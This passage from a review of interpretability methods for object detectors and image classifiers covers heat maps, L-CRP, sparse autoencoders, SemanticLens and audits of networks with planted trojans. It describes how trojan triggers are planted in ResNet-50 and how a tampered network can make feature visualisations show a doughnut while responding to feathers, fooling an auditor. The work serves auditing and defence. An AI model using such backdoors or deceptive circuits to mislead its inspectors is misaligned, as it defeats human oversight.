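Covering the legs lowered detection performance by less than 7 points, while covering the upper half lowered it by 51. The maps alone suggested the opposite. When the researchers covered the legs, the maps became warmer on the upper body, which suggests that the detector can use one part in place of another. Galdi and Giot think the upper body supplies the overall structure of the human figure. The painted images are unnatural, which may exaggerate all the losses, but this would not easily explain why the upper half matters so much more than the lower.

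The result does not hold for every detector and viewpoint. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, real obstacles hid parts of people filmed at street level, and the lower body mattered more for detection than the upper body.

*Det-LIME* (Zhou, Johnston and Bent, 2026) used heat maps to investigate false alarms in drone photographs of harbour seals. The method divides an image into small regions of similar colour and hides random sets of them. It matches the boxes detected in each altered image to the original boxes by overlap and scores them by overlap and confidence, which avoids the problem D-RISE has with a single class. It then fits a linear formula whose coefficients estimate each region's contribution.

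In one photograph, the detector drew a box around black ice. The heat map highlighted dark, high-contrast texture in the ice, which Zhou and colleagues suggest resembled a seal's body. They propose adding more pictures of ice and rock without seals to the training data. This is a sensible use of a heat map because it leads to a specific, testable remedy, though they did not retrain the detector to see whether it worked.

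The study's scores are less convincing. The warmest point lay inside the seal's box for 92% of detections, against 31% for the best rival method. But Det-LIME multiplies each region's coefficient by the share of the region inside the box, and by a weight that falls with distance from the box's centre, to 22% at the corners. This makes the warmest point likely to fall inside the box whatever the detector relies on. A region entirely outside the box always gets zero, so the final map could not show that a detector finds sinks by their taps. To check whether a detector relies on context, an engineer would have to examine the unweighted coefficients.

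### Which property, and which other images

The warm patch on the black ice shows where the evidence was, but not whether the detector responded to the ice's dark colour, the texture of its cracks or its outline. Each possibility would require different training images and lead to different errors. A detector that responds to darkness might also mistake wet rock for a seal, for example, while one that responds to cracks might not. Telling the possibilities apart requires changing one property at a time, such as lightening the ice while leaving its texture alone. Some researchers instead calculate the relevance of learned concepts, such as a texture or a body part, as well as that of image regions.

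When EfficientDet-D0 labelled a dog as a cat, Padmanabhan and colleagues saw the shape of a long tail in the heat map and attributed the error to it. They may be right, but they did not test this by editing the photograph.

A heat map also describes only the image it was made from. A feature that raises the score in one photograph may lower it in another, as with the left-facing dog's head. Averaging the maps of thousands of photographs shows what usually matters in them. But if none of them contains a person wearing reflective strips, or a trojan's trigger, the average map will look the same whether or not the detector fails on images that do.

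## What the network has learned to represent

To find out which property of the black ice made a detector mistake it for a seal, researchers have to work out what the network's units respond to.

Researchers' conclusions about what a detector has learned often combine three claims without separating them. For example, a researcher might say that a detector found a surfer partly by the splashing water around him. The first claim is that the activity of some layer differs depending on whether the image contains splashing water. The second is that this difference raised the score of the box around the surfer. The third is that "splashing water" is the right name for what the network responds to, which might instead be any white, speckled texture.

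A detector can easily represent a feature without using it. A detector trained on COCO also has to find dogs and kites, so its layers carry information about dogs even when it is scoring a box around a person. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a parallel from neuroscience. Researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the viewer will categorise the object.

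The simplest evidence that a layer contains information about a concept comes from a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a label from the layer's activity. If a probe can distinguish photographs with wheelchairs from those without, the layer carries information about wheelchairs, though later layers may not use it. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested probes on objects against different backgrounds. Probes for animals such as the red fox worked better in fields and markedly worse on roads and among buildings. If such a probe misses a fox on a road, the layer may lack the information, or the probe may have learned to rely on fields.

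### Example images and synthetic images

The quickest way to name a unit is to collect the photographs in which its value is highest. If they all show kites, "kite" is the obvious name, but they probably all show sky as well, and the unit may be responding to that. Feature visualisation is meant to avoid such coincidences. A program starts with random noise, computes which small change to each pixel would raise the unit's value, makes those changes and repeats this many times. The result is a synthetic picture of whatever drives the unit to its highest values.

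Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which these pictures are wrong. They started with the classifier InceptionV1, which has one output unit for feathers, F, and another for doughnuts, D. They added a unit E, a small classifier that gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic picture, and combined the three. In simplified form, the new unit is

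A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E)),

where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualisation, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. Anyone who visualises A will therefore see a doughnut, although in photographs A responds to feathers.

Geirhos and colleagues used a circuit with an added classifier to manipulate the visualisations of every unit in the last layer, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a small change to the circuit, they could make the visualisations show the Mona Lisa. Another of their methods needs no added classifier. It works because synthetic pictures usually activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so an extra unit can stay at zero for all photographs and still dominate the visualisation. In one layer of the classifier ResNet-50, this made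 the visualisations for all 512 units nearly identical without changing the accuracy.

This happens only if somebody tampers with the network, so it matters mainly to a regulator or customer who doesn't trust the supplier. But Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unaltered InceptionV1. If a synthetic picture of a cat shows what the network responds to in real cats, it should activate roughly the same units as a photograph of a cat does in each layer. They measured this on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same category and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different categories. Through the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic pictures scored close to 0, which means the activity for a synthetic cat was about as different from that for a real cat as the activity for a pizza would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

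This test covers only the output units, whose correct names are known in advance. It does not overturn the account of the curve units in the middle of InceptionV1, which researchers also supported with evidence from rotated photographs, artificial curves and the network's weights.

More generally, the images that give a unit its highest and lowest values don't determine how it responds to other images. Suppose two units each take one input between 0 and 1. The first unit's value equals its input, while the second stays at 0 until the input reaches 0.99 and then rises steeply to 1. Both are highest at 1, so the same picture can represent both, but at 0.9 the first gives 0.9 and the second gives 0. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, if someone knows only the images that give a unit its highest and lowest values, no method of predicting its other values is guaranteed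 to beat always guessing the midpoint of its range.

The proof concerns the worst case, and feature visualisation could be more reliable for trained units. Experiments by Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that for many units it is not, since people who had studied synthetic pictures did little better than chance once the new photographs were less extreme. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis. Example photographs are somewhat better for suggesting what to name a unit, but neither kind of picture shows whether the unit affected a particular detection.

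### Tracing a detection back to its concepts

*Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method for investigating which features a detector uses, called L-CRP (concept relevance propagation for localisation models), and tests it on real detectors. L-CRP divides the class score of one box among the units of the layer before, then among the units of the layer before that, and so on back to the pixels. A unit's share of the score is called its relevance.

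Let zᵢⱼ be the contribution of unit i to unit j in the next layer, which is the value of i multiplied by the weight between them. Let zⱼ be the sum of all contributions to j. The relevance that j passes back to i is

R(i←j) = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ.

Suppose unit j has a relevance of 2 and receives contributions of 3 from a unit for splashing water, 2 from a unit for torsos and −1 from a unit for sky. The contributions add up to 4, so the water unit gets 3/4 × 2 = 1.5 of the relevance, the torso unit gets 1 and the sky unit gets −0.5. These shares add up to unit j's relevance of 2. Each unit's total relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the units it feeds into.

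The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 3 and −2.9 sum to 0.1, so the same relevance of 2 splits into 60 and −58. Practical versions therefore modify the rule. LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, LRP-γ gives extra weight to positive contributions, and LRP-z⁺ counts only positive contributions.

To find where in the image a concept was relevant, the program sets the relevance of all other units in that layer to zero and carries only the remaining relevance back to the pixels. For the surfer, this gives separate heat maps for splashing water and for torsos, which an ordinary heat map would merge. The researchers then name each unit from photographs in which it was most relevant, rather than most active. This matters when a horse has a rider, because units for people will be active even if they contribute nothing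 to the box around the horse.

To check that relevance reflects use, Dreyer and colleagues ran deletion and insertion tests on units instead of pixels. They switched units off or restored them one by one, starting with the most relevant, and recorded how much the class score changed. Higher scores are better in both tests:

| How units were ranked | YOLOv5, switching off | YOLOv6, switching off | YOLOv5, restoring | YOLOv6, restoring |
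|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-ε | 2.39 | 1.45 | 2.78 | 1.37 |
| LRP-γ | 2.02 | 1.34 | 2.60 | 1.72 |
| Plain gradient | 1.81 | 1.09 | 2.38 | 1.19 |
| Average activity | 1.43 | 1.00 | 2.09 | 1.35 |

Relevance was a better guide than activity, which would make sense if many active units respond to other objects in the photograph. But the choice of LRP rule matters, because the advantage of LRP-ε nearly disappeared in one of the four tests.

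A full explanation would also take a lot of work. To account for 80% of the relevance in YOLOv6, an analyst would have to study 18% to 23% of the units, depending on the version of the rule. In a layer with 512 units, that is about 90 to 120. For YOLOv5, the share was 35% to 53%. As tested, L-CRP also treats each unit as a single concept, which is doubtful because of superposition, though the researchers point out that it could also be applied to combinations of units.

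### Kites, dogs and surfboards

L-CRP shows where each concept was relevant, so it can be used to measure how much the detector relies on context. Dreyer and colleagues define a concept's context score as the share of its positive relevance that lies outside the object's box, averaged over many detections. If the map for splashing water in one photograph has a positive relevance of 6 outside the surfer's box and 2 inside it, the score for that photograph is 6/8 = 0.75.

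In one late layer of YOLOv6, "person" detections drew on units for kites, horses, beaches and splashing water. COCO contains many photographs of people flying kites, riding, walking on the sand or surfing, so each of these is some evidence that a person is nearby.

The same unit can play different roles for different classes. One unit responded to a wavy texture in the blankets on beds, the feathers of birds and the water around boats. An analyst who had looked only at boats might have called it a "water" unit, which would be wrong for birds. Because the texture is part of the object for birds but context for boats, the context score has to be calculated separately for each class.

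Dreyer and colleagues checked the scores by altering the backgrounds of 60 detections, for example by covering them with grey or random noise, and measuring how much each concept's relevance changed. If the relevance of splashing water drops from 0.8 to 0.2, its background sensitivity is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Context scores correlated with this sensitivity at 0.80 in YOLOv5 and 0.71 in YOLOv6. Scores based on activity correlated only slightly less (0.71 and 0.66) but greatly overestimated the amount of context, because a unit for giraffe skin, for example, is active on every giraffe in the picture, not just the one in the box.

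These correlations are weaker evidence than they may appear. The sensitivity measures a change in relevance, not in the detector's score, so the same formula produces both numbers being compared. Changing the photograph or the network and observing the detection gives more direct evidence.

The researchers had noticed that frisbee detections relied on units for dogs. When they painted the dog out of a photograph, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee. They also switched off the dog units while leaving the photographs unedited. The raw class score for the frisbee fell by about 6% if there was a dog in the picture and hardly changed if there was none.

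A 6% fall in the raw score is small. If a detector converts raw scores to confidence with the usual logistic function, a fall from 2.0 to 1.88 lowers confidence from 88.1% to 86.8%. The detector would then miss a frisbee only if its confidence were already close to the threshold. This may have happened in the painted photograph, but painting also removes every trace of the dog, including any that unnamed units carry, and may leave unnatural marks. Later layers could also partly compensate for the missing units, as Hu and colleagues report for language models. The 6% therefore estimates how much the score depends on those particular units, and its dependence on dogs could be larger.

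Switching off the units for people lowered the surfboard scores more than switching off the units for surfboards lowered the person scores. In the training data, 97% of photographs with a surfboard also contain a person, but only 5% of photographs with a person contain a surfboard. In some photographs, switching off three background units was enough to make YOLOv6 miss the surfboard.

This is partly reassuring for person detection. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that people appear in so many settings that relying on any one setting helps the network less. But COCO is much more varied than the photographs used to train many pedestrian detectors, and the study did not test a detector trained only on street images, where a shortcut such as pavements could be more useful.

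### Sparse autoencoders

L-CRP gives misleading results if a unit has several unrelated meanings, which sparse autoencoders are meant to separate. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use a standard version. It turns one layer's activity x into a longer list of feature strengths f, then tries to rebuild x from them:

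f = ReLU(W₁(x − b₂) + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂.

W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are biases. Each column of W₂ is one entry in the dictionary, the direction in the layer's activity that the feature stands for. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activity. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In another common version, the program keeps the k strongest features and sets the rest to zero.

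Researchers hope that an activity pattern described by a few features will be easier to understand than one spread over hundreds of units. But the objective doesn't measure how the original network uses its activity, so the autoencoder can learn features that the network does not represent separately. Suppose a layer stores "person" as (1, 0) and "bicycle" as (0, 1), so a cyclist produces (1, 1). The autoencoder can rebuild this from the two features at strength 1 each, for a total of 2. If it has a spare dictionary entry, it can instead use a single feature pointing along (0.71, 0.71) at strength 1.41. With λ = 0.1, the penalty falls from 0.20 to 0.14. If cyclists are common, training will tend to favour a "cyclist" feature, even though the network stores people and bicycles separately. The "person" feature may then stay at zero for cyclists, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the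 network doesn't represent them as people.

Sparse autoencoders have found features that people had missed. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained them on five early layers of InceptionV1, using dictionaries with two to eight times as many features as the layer had units. The autoencoders filled gaps in the family of curve detectors and separated some units that earlier researchers could not classify. One of these units contributed to features for brightness gradients in various directions and for colour contrasts. Another, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a feature for boundaries in general and one for boundaries with fur.

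Gorton looked at photographs from ten levels of a feature's activity, avoiding the common mistake of looking only at the strongest. One result depended strongly on the autoencoder's settings. The autoencoder split a unit that responded to curves in two very different orientations into three features, one for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more with a heavier penalty, which weakened the double feature and strengthened the single ones. The study offers examples, not a systematic count. It shows that the features are present and gives them plausible names, but does not test whether InceptionV1 uses them.

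### Removing blue feathers and sand

Stevens and colleagues tested use by changing one feature at a time. They ran an image through a vision transformer, rewrote the activity of one layer as features, lowered the strength of one feature and passed the result on. Since an autoencoder never rebuilds the activity perfectly, they also added back whatever it had failed to reproduce. Setting feature i to zero then amounts to

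x′ = x − fᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction in the dictionary. Nothing else in the activity changes.

One experiment used a layer of CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, and a dictionary of 24,576 features. A classifier identified the bird in a photograph as a blue jay. When the researchers lowered a feature that responded to blue feathers, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Another experiment used the network DINOv2 with an added layer that labelled each part of a scene. When the researchers suppressed a feature for sand, the network relabelled the beach as "earth, ground" and "water", while labels elsewhere hardly changed.

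These results support both the claim that the features are used and the claim that their names are right, because the researchers predicted a specific change and it occurred. However, the results are single examples, and the researchers had added the final classifiers themselves. It would also help to suppress random directions by the same amount, to see how often the label changes anyway. In principle, one could run the same experiment on a detector by suppressing a "pavement" feature and counting how many people the detector then misses.

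The study also shows how a feature can be misnamed. The researchers looked in DINOv2 for a counterpart to a CLIP feature that responded to Brazilian scenes. They found one that responded to their pictures of Brazil, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most strongly showed lamps. If they had tested the feature only on the pictures of Brazil, they would have given it the wrong name.

Other studies of vision networks also report limits. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested features of an aircraft classifier by blurring parts of the image and by suppressing the features. Several features matched recognisable parts of aircraft, but some had more than one meaning, and it was hard to tell exactly where in the image they applied. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) notes that the usual method,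 looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly, works only if the feature responds to something in one place. In a vision transformer, a feature may be active at one patch because of something elsewhere in the image.

### Whether the features are real and repeatable

Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same layer may not learn the same features. The most detailed evidence comes from language models. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares features learned from different amounts of data with those from a reference run on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). In one setting, 2% of the features closely matched a reference feature after training on 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. Yet even the small runs reconstructed the layer's activity almost as well as the reference run, so an autoencoder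 can have a low error and still learn largely different features.

Autoencoders trained from different random starts also learn different features, according to earlier work that Ghosh and colleagues summarise. The features that do not reappear tend to carry little information individually, and groups of them cover much the same range of activity from one run to the next. Two runs may therefore find the same overall content in the layer but divide it into different features. This matters more to an engineer who wants to switch off a particular feature than to one who wants to know whether a detector represents wheelchairs. Training several autoencoders and keeping only the features that reappear would be a sensible precaution.

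A feature can also look clear but respond unreliably. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected texts that activated a feature, had a language model write similar ones, and checked how often the feature responded to them. Of 1,347 features that had scored well on interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 to no more than a fifth. Poor imitation does not explain these failures, because human judges rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of genuine examples.

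Only 6% of the clear features were this unreliable, but the researchers had already excluded most features from the study, including rare ones. If a "wheelchair" feature in a detector responded to only half of wheelchair users, removing it would reveal little about how the detector handled the other half. Larger dictionaries made the problem worse on average, although *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* found that they helped to produce features with a single meaning in CLIP and similar networks. A larger dictionary may therefore give features that are purer but miss more of the cases they seem to describe.

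Another difficulty is that testing many features produces many chance links. If all 24,576 features from the CLIP experiment were tested for a link with wheelchairs at the usual 5% significance level, about 1,229 would appear linked even if none were. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapted a statistical method to limit these false links. The method creates a decoy for each feature, with the same pattern of correlations but no connection to the labels. A feature passes only if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its decoy. In a small language model, 129 of the 512 most active features passed when tested for a link with whether a film review was positive or negative. The expected share of false links among those that passed was at most 10%.

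Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations is too strong, because a feature for place names would fail this test and still be real. The test also measures whether features are associated with the label, not whether the language model uses them.

Few researchers have applied sparse autoencoders to object detectors, and the results above do not show how well the method would work on a person detector. The closest applications are to networks that turn camera images directly into driving decisions and networks that answer in words. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) studies the driving networks. Its autoencoder orders its dictionary from general features to specific ones and requires each feature to be a weighted average of activity that the network produced. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) examines false alarms from the networks that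 answer in words about excavators striking construction workers. It uses sparse autoencoders to look for separate features for the worker, the excavator and the spatial relation between them. A person detector would need a similar separation, since a person beside a bicycle and a person riding one may need different boxes.

### Searching the units by text

Inspecting thousands of units or features by eye is slow. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* presents a way to search them by typing in a description. For each unit, SemanticLens collects about 30 images that activate it strongly and crops them to the relevant part. A CLIP-type network then turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the program averages the lists. CLIP also turns text into such lists, and matching images and texts get similar ones, so the program can compare the unit's average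 with the list for a phrase such as "palm tree". The unit's score is its similarity to the phrase minus its similarity to an empty description, so a unit with similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 scores 0.10.

The researchers searched the units of ResNet50v2, an ImageNet classifier, for specific concepts. A search for "person" found one unit that responded to hijabs and another that responded to people with dark skin. The classifier also used the dark-skin unit to recognise steel drums. Other searches found units for watermarks. A search for cattle breeds found no unit that matched Angus or Hereford. This suggests that the network has not learned to represent those breeds, though it could represent them with a combination of units, which the search would miss.

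SemanticLens can also check whether a network relies on the concepts people expect it to use. For the category "ox", the researchers listed valid concepts, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and spurious ones, such as palm trees. They then calculated which units were relevant to the network's "ox" output and which list each unit matched. The relevant units included ones for palm trees, carts and Indian people, evidently because many of the training photographs show farmers working with oxen.

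They then tested whether these units could cause errors, using synthetic images that contained palm trees, carts or people but no ox. When the images contained only one of these spurious concepts, a randomly chosen real ox photograph had a higher "ox" score than a randomly chosen synthetic image more than 98% of the time. With all three together, that figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's five highest-ranked categories in more than half of the synthetic images. Testing each concept separately would therefore have underestimated the problem.

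The researchers repeated the comparison for 26 other categories and found none in which all the relevant units matched valid concepts. For example, the network used snow to recognise shovels and children to recognise screwdrivers. Not all such reliance is harmful, and the result depends on which concepts people think to list as valid. Someone still needs to inspect the units that match neither list. The name given to each unit also depends on CLIP and on the images that activate it most strongly, which can make the unit seem clearer than it is.

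All these tests used image classifiers. L-CRP can calculate how relevant each unit is to a single bounding box, so a version for person detectors seems feasible. An engineer could then type "pavement" or "reflective strip" and see whether matching units contributed to detections of people.

Removing correctly named units may not stop a network from relying on what they represent. The researchers also used SemanticLens on a network that classifies photographs of skin as melanoma or not. It relied on rulers, sticking plasters and reddened skin, which should be irrelevant. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-to-last layer whose names matched these features. Accuracy on melanoma photographs without these distractions improved slightly, from 71.4% to 72.8%, but when the researchers artificially reddened the skin in other photographs, accuracy on the non-melanoma cases still fell by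 more than 20%. Only retraining with artificial distractions greatly reduced the effect. Removing the units was probably not enough because the remaining units carried some of the same information. An engineer who removed every "pavement" unit from a person detector would therefore still need to test it on people standing on grass.

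## Whether interpretability tools find failures nobody has listed

An engineer who searches a network's units for "pavement" already suspects that pavements matter. A tool would be more useful if it helped engineers find weaknesses nobody had thought of, such as a detector missing people who are pushing shopping trolleys. To test whether a tool can do this, researchers plant a fault in a network and count how often people who haven't been told about the fault find it with the tool.

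Planting a fault is a fairer test than asking whether an explanation looks plausible, because the researchers know the right answer and can reject a wrong explanation however good it looks. A convincing picture of a doughnut, for example, can be the wrong explanation of a unit that responds to feathers. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that claims about how a network works should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and a planted fault makes them easy to falsify. A good test also measures how well people do without the tool. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which concerns language models, credits a tool only with the improvement over an examiner who doesn't have it.

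Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training tends to tie a planted trigger strongly to one response, while a natural weakness may depend a little on several things at once. The examiner also knows there is a fault to find. *Would this change your answer?* describes it as unclear whether success with planted behaviour carries over to behaviour that arises naturally.

### Twelve trojans in an image classifier

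The main test of this kind for vision networks is by Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted twelve trojans in ResNet-50, a classifier trained on ImageNet, by altering a small share of the training photographs or their labels and training for two more passes. There were four trojans of each type:

| Type of trigger | Example | Resulting answer | How often the four triggers worked |
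|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the photograph | smiley emoji | bullfrog | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | elephant skin | ice cream | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | fork | cicada | 31–43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one category of photograph. A strawberry patch, for example, made the classifier label a red wolf as a goose but had no such effect on other animals. The object triggers are probably the most realistic, because classifiers also learn on their own to associate forks with food.

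Accuracy on clean photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. Someone without the original network for comparison would have no reason to suspect the new score.

Casper and colleagues made the test easier for heat maps by using photographs that already contained a patch trigger. They made maps with 16 methods and measured how closely each map matched the true position of the patch. For comparison, they used a simple edge detector, which ignores the network. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records the change in the score, consistently beat the edge detector on both networks tested. Five other methods were modestly better than the edge detector on average.

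The measure is strict, because a map has to fill the whole square patch to get the top score. If the network recognised the smiley by its eyes and mouth, a faithful map would mark only those and score lower. In a revised version of *Auditing Visualizations* (2022), Denain and Steinhardt interpret the same results more favourably, noting that most of the maps located the trigger approximately. They also cite an earlier study, *What Do You See?* (2020), which tried seven heat-map methods on 36 classifiers with trojans and found that most of the methods failed to locate the triggers.

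### What a thousand people saw in synthetic images

An engineer looking for an unknown trigger has no photographs known to contain it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested nine methods that produce pictures to push the network towards a chosen answer, such as "bullfrog". Depending on the method, the picture is a synthetic image that strongly activates a unit, a synthetic patch that changes the network's answer when pasted into a photograph, or a piece of a real photograph that does the same.

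The researchers divided 1,000 participants into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one method, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine methods. For each trojan, participants used the pictures to choose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best single method scored 49% on average. If people guessed at random whenever they failed to recognise a trigger, that score would mean they recognised it about 42% of the time. The group that saw all the pictures did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. None of the methods worked in general for style triggers. Pictures of units inside the network helped less than pictures of the output unit for the chosen answer, perhaps because several inner units detect a trigger together and also respond to many other things.

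A real audit would be harder because nobody would supply a list of eight options that included the right one, and the engineer might not know which wrong answer to investigate. The second difficulty matters less for a person detector, since the engineer already knows that the dangerous outcome is failing to draw a box around someone. The engineer could search for any pattern that causes this failure. The search might turn up a pattern unrelated to the trojan, but that would still be a real weakness.

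Casper and colleagues found such unplanted weaknesses in another ImageNet classifier, ResNet-18, by automatically searching 265,457 pieces of real images. Pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope could make the classifier output "carton", and pasting a young child beside a tandem bicycle could make it output "tricycle". With pedestrian safety in mind, they then looked for pieces that would make it misclassify ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic object. Only one of the 1,000 selected pieces worked on at least half of the clothing photographs, but for 87 of the 100 pairs of clothing and traffic object, at least one piece worked on at least one photograph.

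These searches found failures that nobody had listed. However, each pasted piece covered about 15% of the photograph, so some may have worked by hiding the original object. The experiment also used a classifier, so it does not show how often such pieces would make a detector miss a person.

### Naming four secret triggers

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest based on the same classifier. A team led by Yun beat the 49% record by improving a method that creates patches with an image generator.

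The other challenge was closer to a real audit. The classifier had four more trojans, triggered by a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. The organisers kept these triggers secret, and the teams had to name them using any method they liked. Two of the five teams named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon. Naming a secret trigger is more impressive than picking one from eight options, especially as these triggers worked in only 18% to 40% of cases.

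Both fully successful teams compared the classifier with a clean one. Nicolson's method, for example, measures how sensitive an answer such as "drum" is to many concepts in both networks, then shows the examiner a list of words for the concepts whose sensitivity differs most. This works well if someone has added a trojan to a network whose clean version is still available. It would probably work less well for natural shortcuts, because another detector trained on the same street photographs is likely to have learned them too.

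Style triggers remained hard to find. The organisers suggest that current methods may be unable to reveal them, or that ordinary participants may be unable to recognise them. The nearest equivalents for a car's camera might be changes to the whole picture, such as those caused by fog or a dirty lens.

More recent tests with planted faults cover other kinds of models. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) used a language model to test programs that predict whether patients will die. In all three attempts, the language model found that the effect of age was reversed in one program, but it never found the reversed effect of a visuospatial disorder in another. A fixed script found both faults. Such a script is feasible when a model has a short list of named inputs to check one by one, which a photograph does not provide. *How to train your model organism*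 (2026) lets an automated examiner both converse with a clinical language model and inspect its inner workings, because anyone able to inspect a model could also question it.

Object detectors have featured in trojan-hunting contests too. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) lists them among the 18 types of model in TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that working backwards from the network to a possible trigger was arguably the most successful approach, though it needed a lot of computing. Looking for unusual statistics in the parameters was faster, but it worked best on small models and when clean models were available for comparison. The programme also found that networks often develop "natural trojans", weaknesses that come from shortcuts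 in ordinary training data, and that some of the same methods can help to find them. This is evidence that skill at finding planted faults transfers at least partly to faults that nobody planted.

### Abnormal networks with normal-looking explanations

Noticing that a network is abnormal is easier than naming its fault. Denain and Steinhardt trained or collected 24 abnormal versions of ResNet-50 and compared them with 12 normal ones, which differed from one another only in their random starting point. They used four kinds of heat map and one kind of synthetic picture, called a caricature, which exaggerates what a layer detects in a photograph.

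For each photograph, they calculated an anomaly score:

A = (average distance from the suspect network's picture to the normal networks' pictures) / (average distance between the normal networks' pictures).

If the suspect network's heat map differs from the normal ones by 0.6 on average, and the normal ones differ from one another by 0.3, the score is 2. A method flagged a network if the network's average score over 50 ordinary photographs was higher than every normal network's.

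All five methods flagged most of the networks whose accuracy had clearly suffered, which an ordinary test would also have exposed. They did much worse on networks that behaved abnormally only on certain images:

| Method | Trojan (6 networks) | Trained with class numbers printed on photographs (4) | Trained with faces blurred (1) | Trained without one category (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
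| Integrated gradients | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the most worrying for person detection. One of these networks was trained without backpacks and misclassified every backpack, yet its pictures for ordinary photographs looked normal. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that the missing category hardly changed the learned features because categories share most of them. A detector trained without wheelchair users might look just as normal. With two other measures of distance, some methods flagged one of the three networks that lacked a category, but most still flagged none.

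Heat maps did better when some of the images contained the trojan's trigger. For every kind of heat map and every trojan, an image with the trigger had a higher anomaly score than an ordinary image in 94% to 100% of comparisons. So heat maps can help pick out suspicious images if some images contain the trigger and a set of normal networks is available.

Denain and Steinhardt designed these tests to be easy. The normal networks were unusually alike, and half of the trojans came from altering 30% to 50% of the training data. They therefore consider failing a test strong evidence against a method, and passing only weak evidence for it.

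### When the examiner does not know the shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, investigated how much it helps to know what to look for. They trained classifiers of X-rays and dog photographs to rely on one of three artificial shortcuts: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To confirm that a classifier relied on its shortcut, they required that adding the shortcut to other images change the classifier's answer more than 85% of the time.

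When the researchers knew the shortcut and used images that contained it, heat maps could reveal the tag or the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the images did not contain the shortcut, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish the faulty classifiers from normal ones. Heat maps also highlighted the shortcut in classifiers that did not rely on it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some had been warned about possible shortcuts. None of the explanations helped the unwarned participants detect the problem. Even among those warned, only a method that measures reliance on named concepts helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

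*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. But it also compares explanations from faulty and normal networks, and an engineer checking a new detector may have no normal network to compare it with. Sparse autoencoders may offer another way, because they produce a list of features without anyone naming them in advance. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used one to automate the search for misleading concepts in a chest X-ray classifier.

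### A marker on every car

Hogan (2025), in *Explainable AI for Object Detection from Autonomous Vehicles*, planted a fault in the YOLOv5 detector. He placed an artificial marker at the centre of every car in a set of drone photographs, trained the detector on them, and trained a second detector on the unmarked photographs for comparison. The detector trained on the marked photographs could classify a car without the marker as a van and a bus with the marker as a car.

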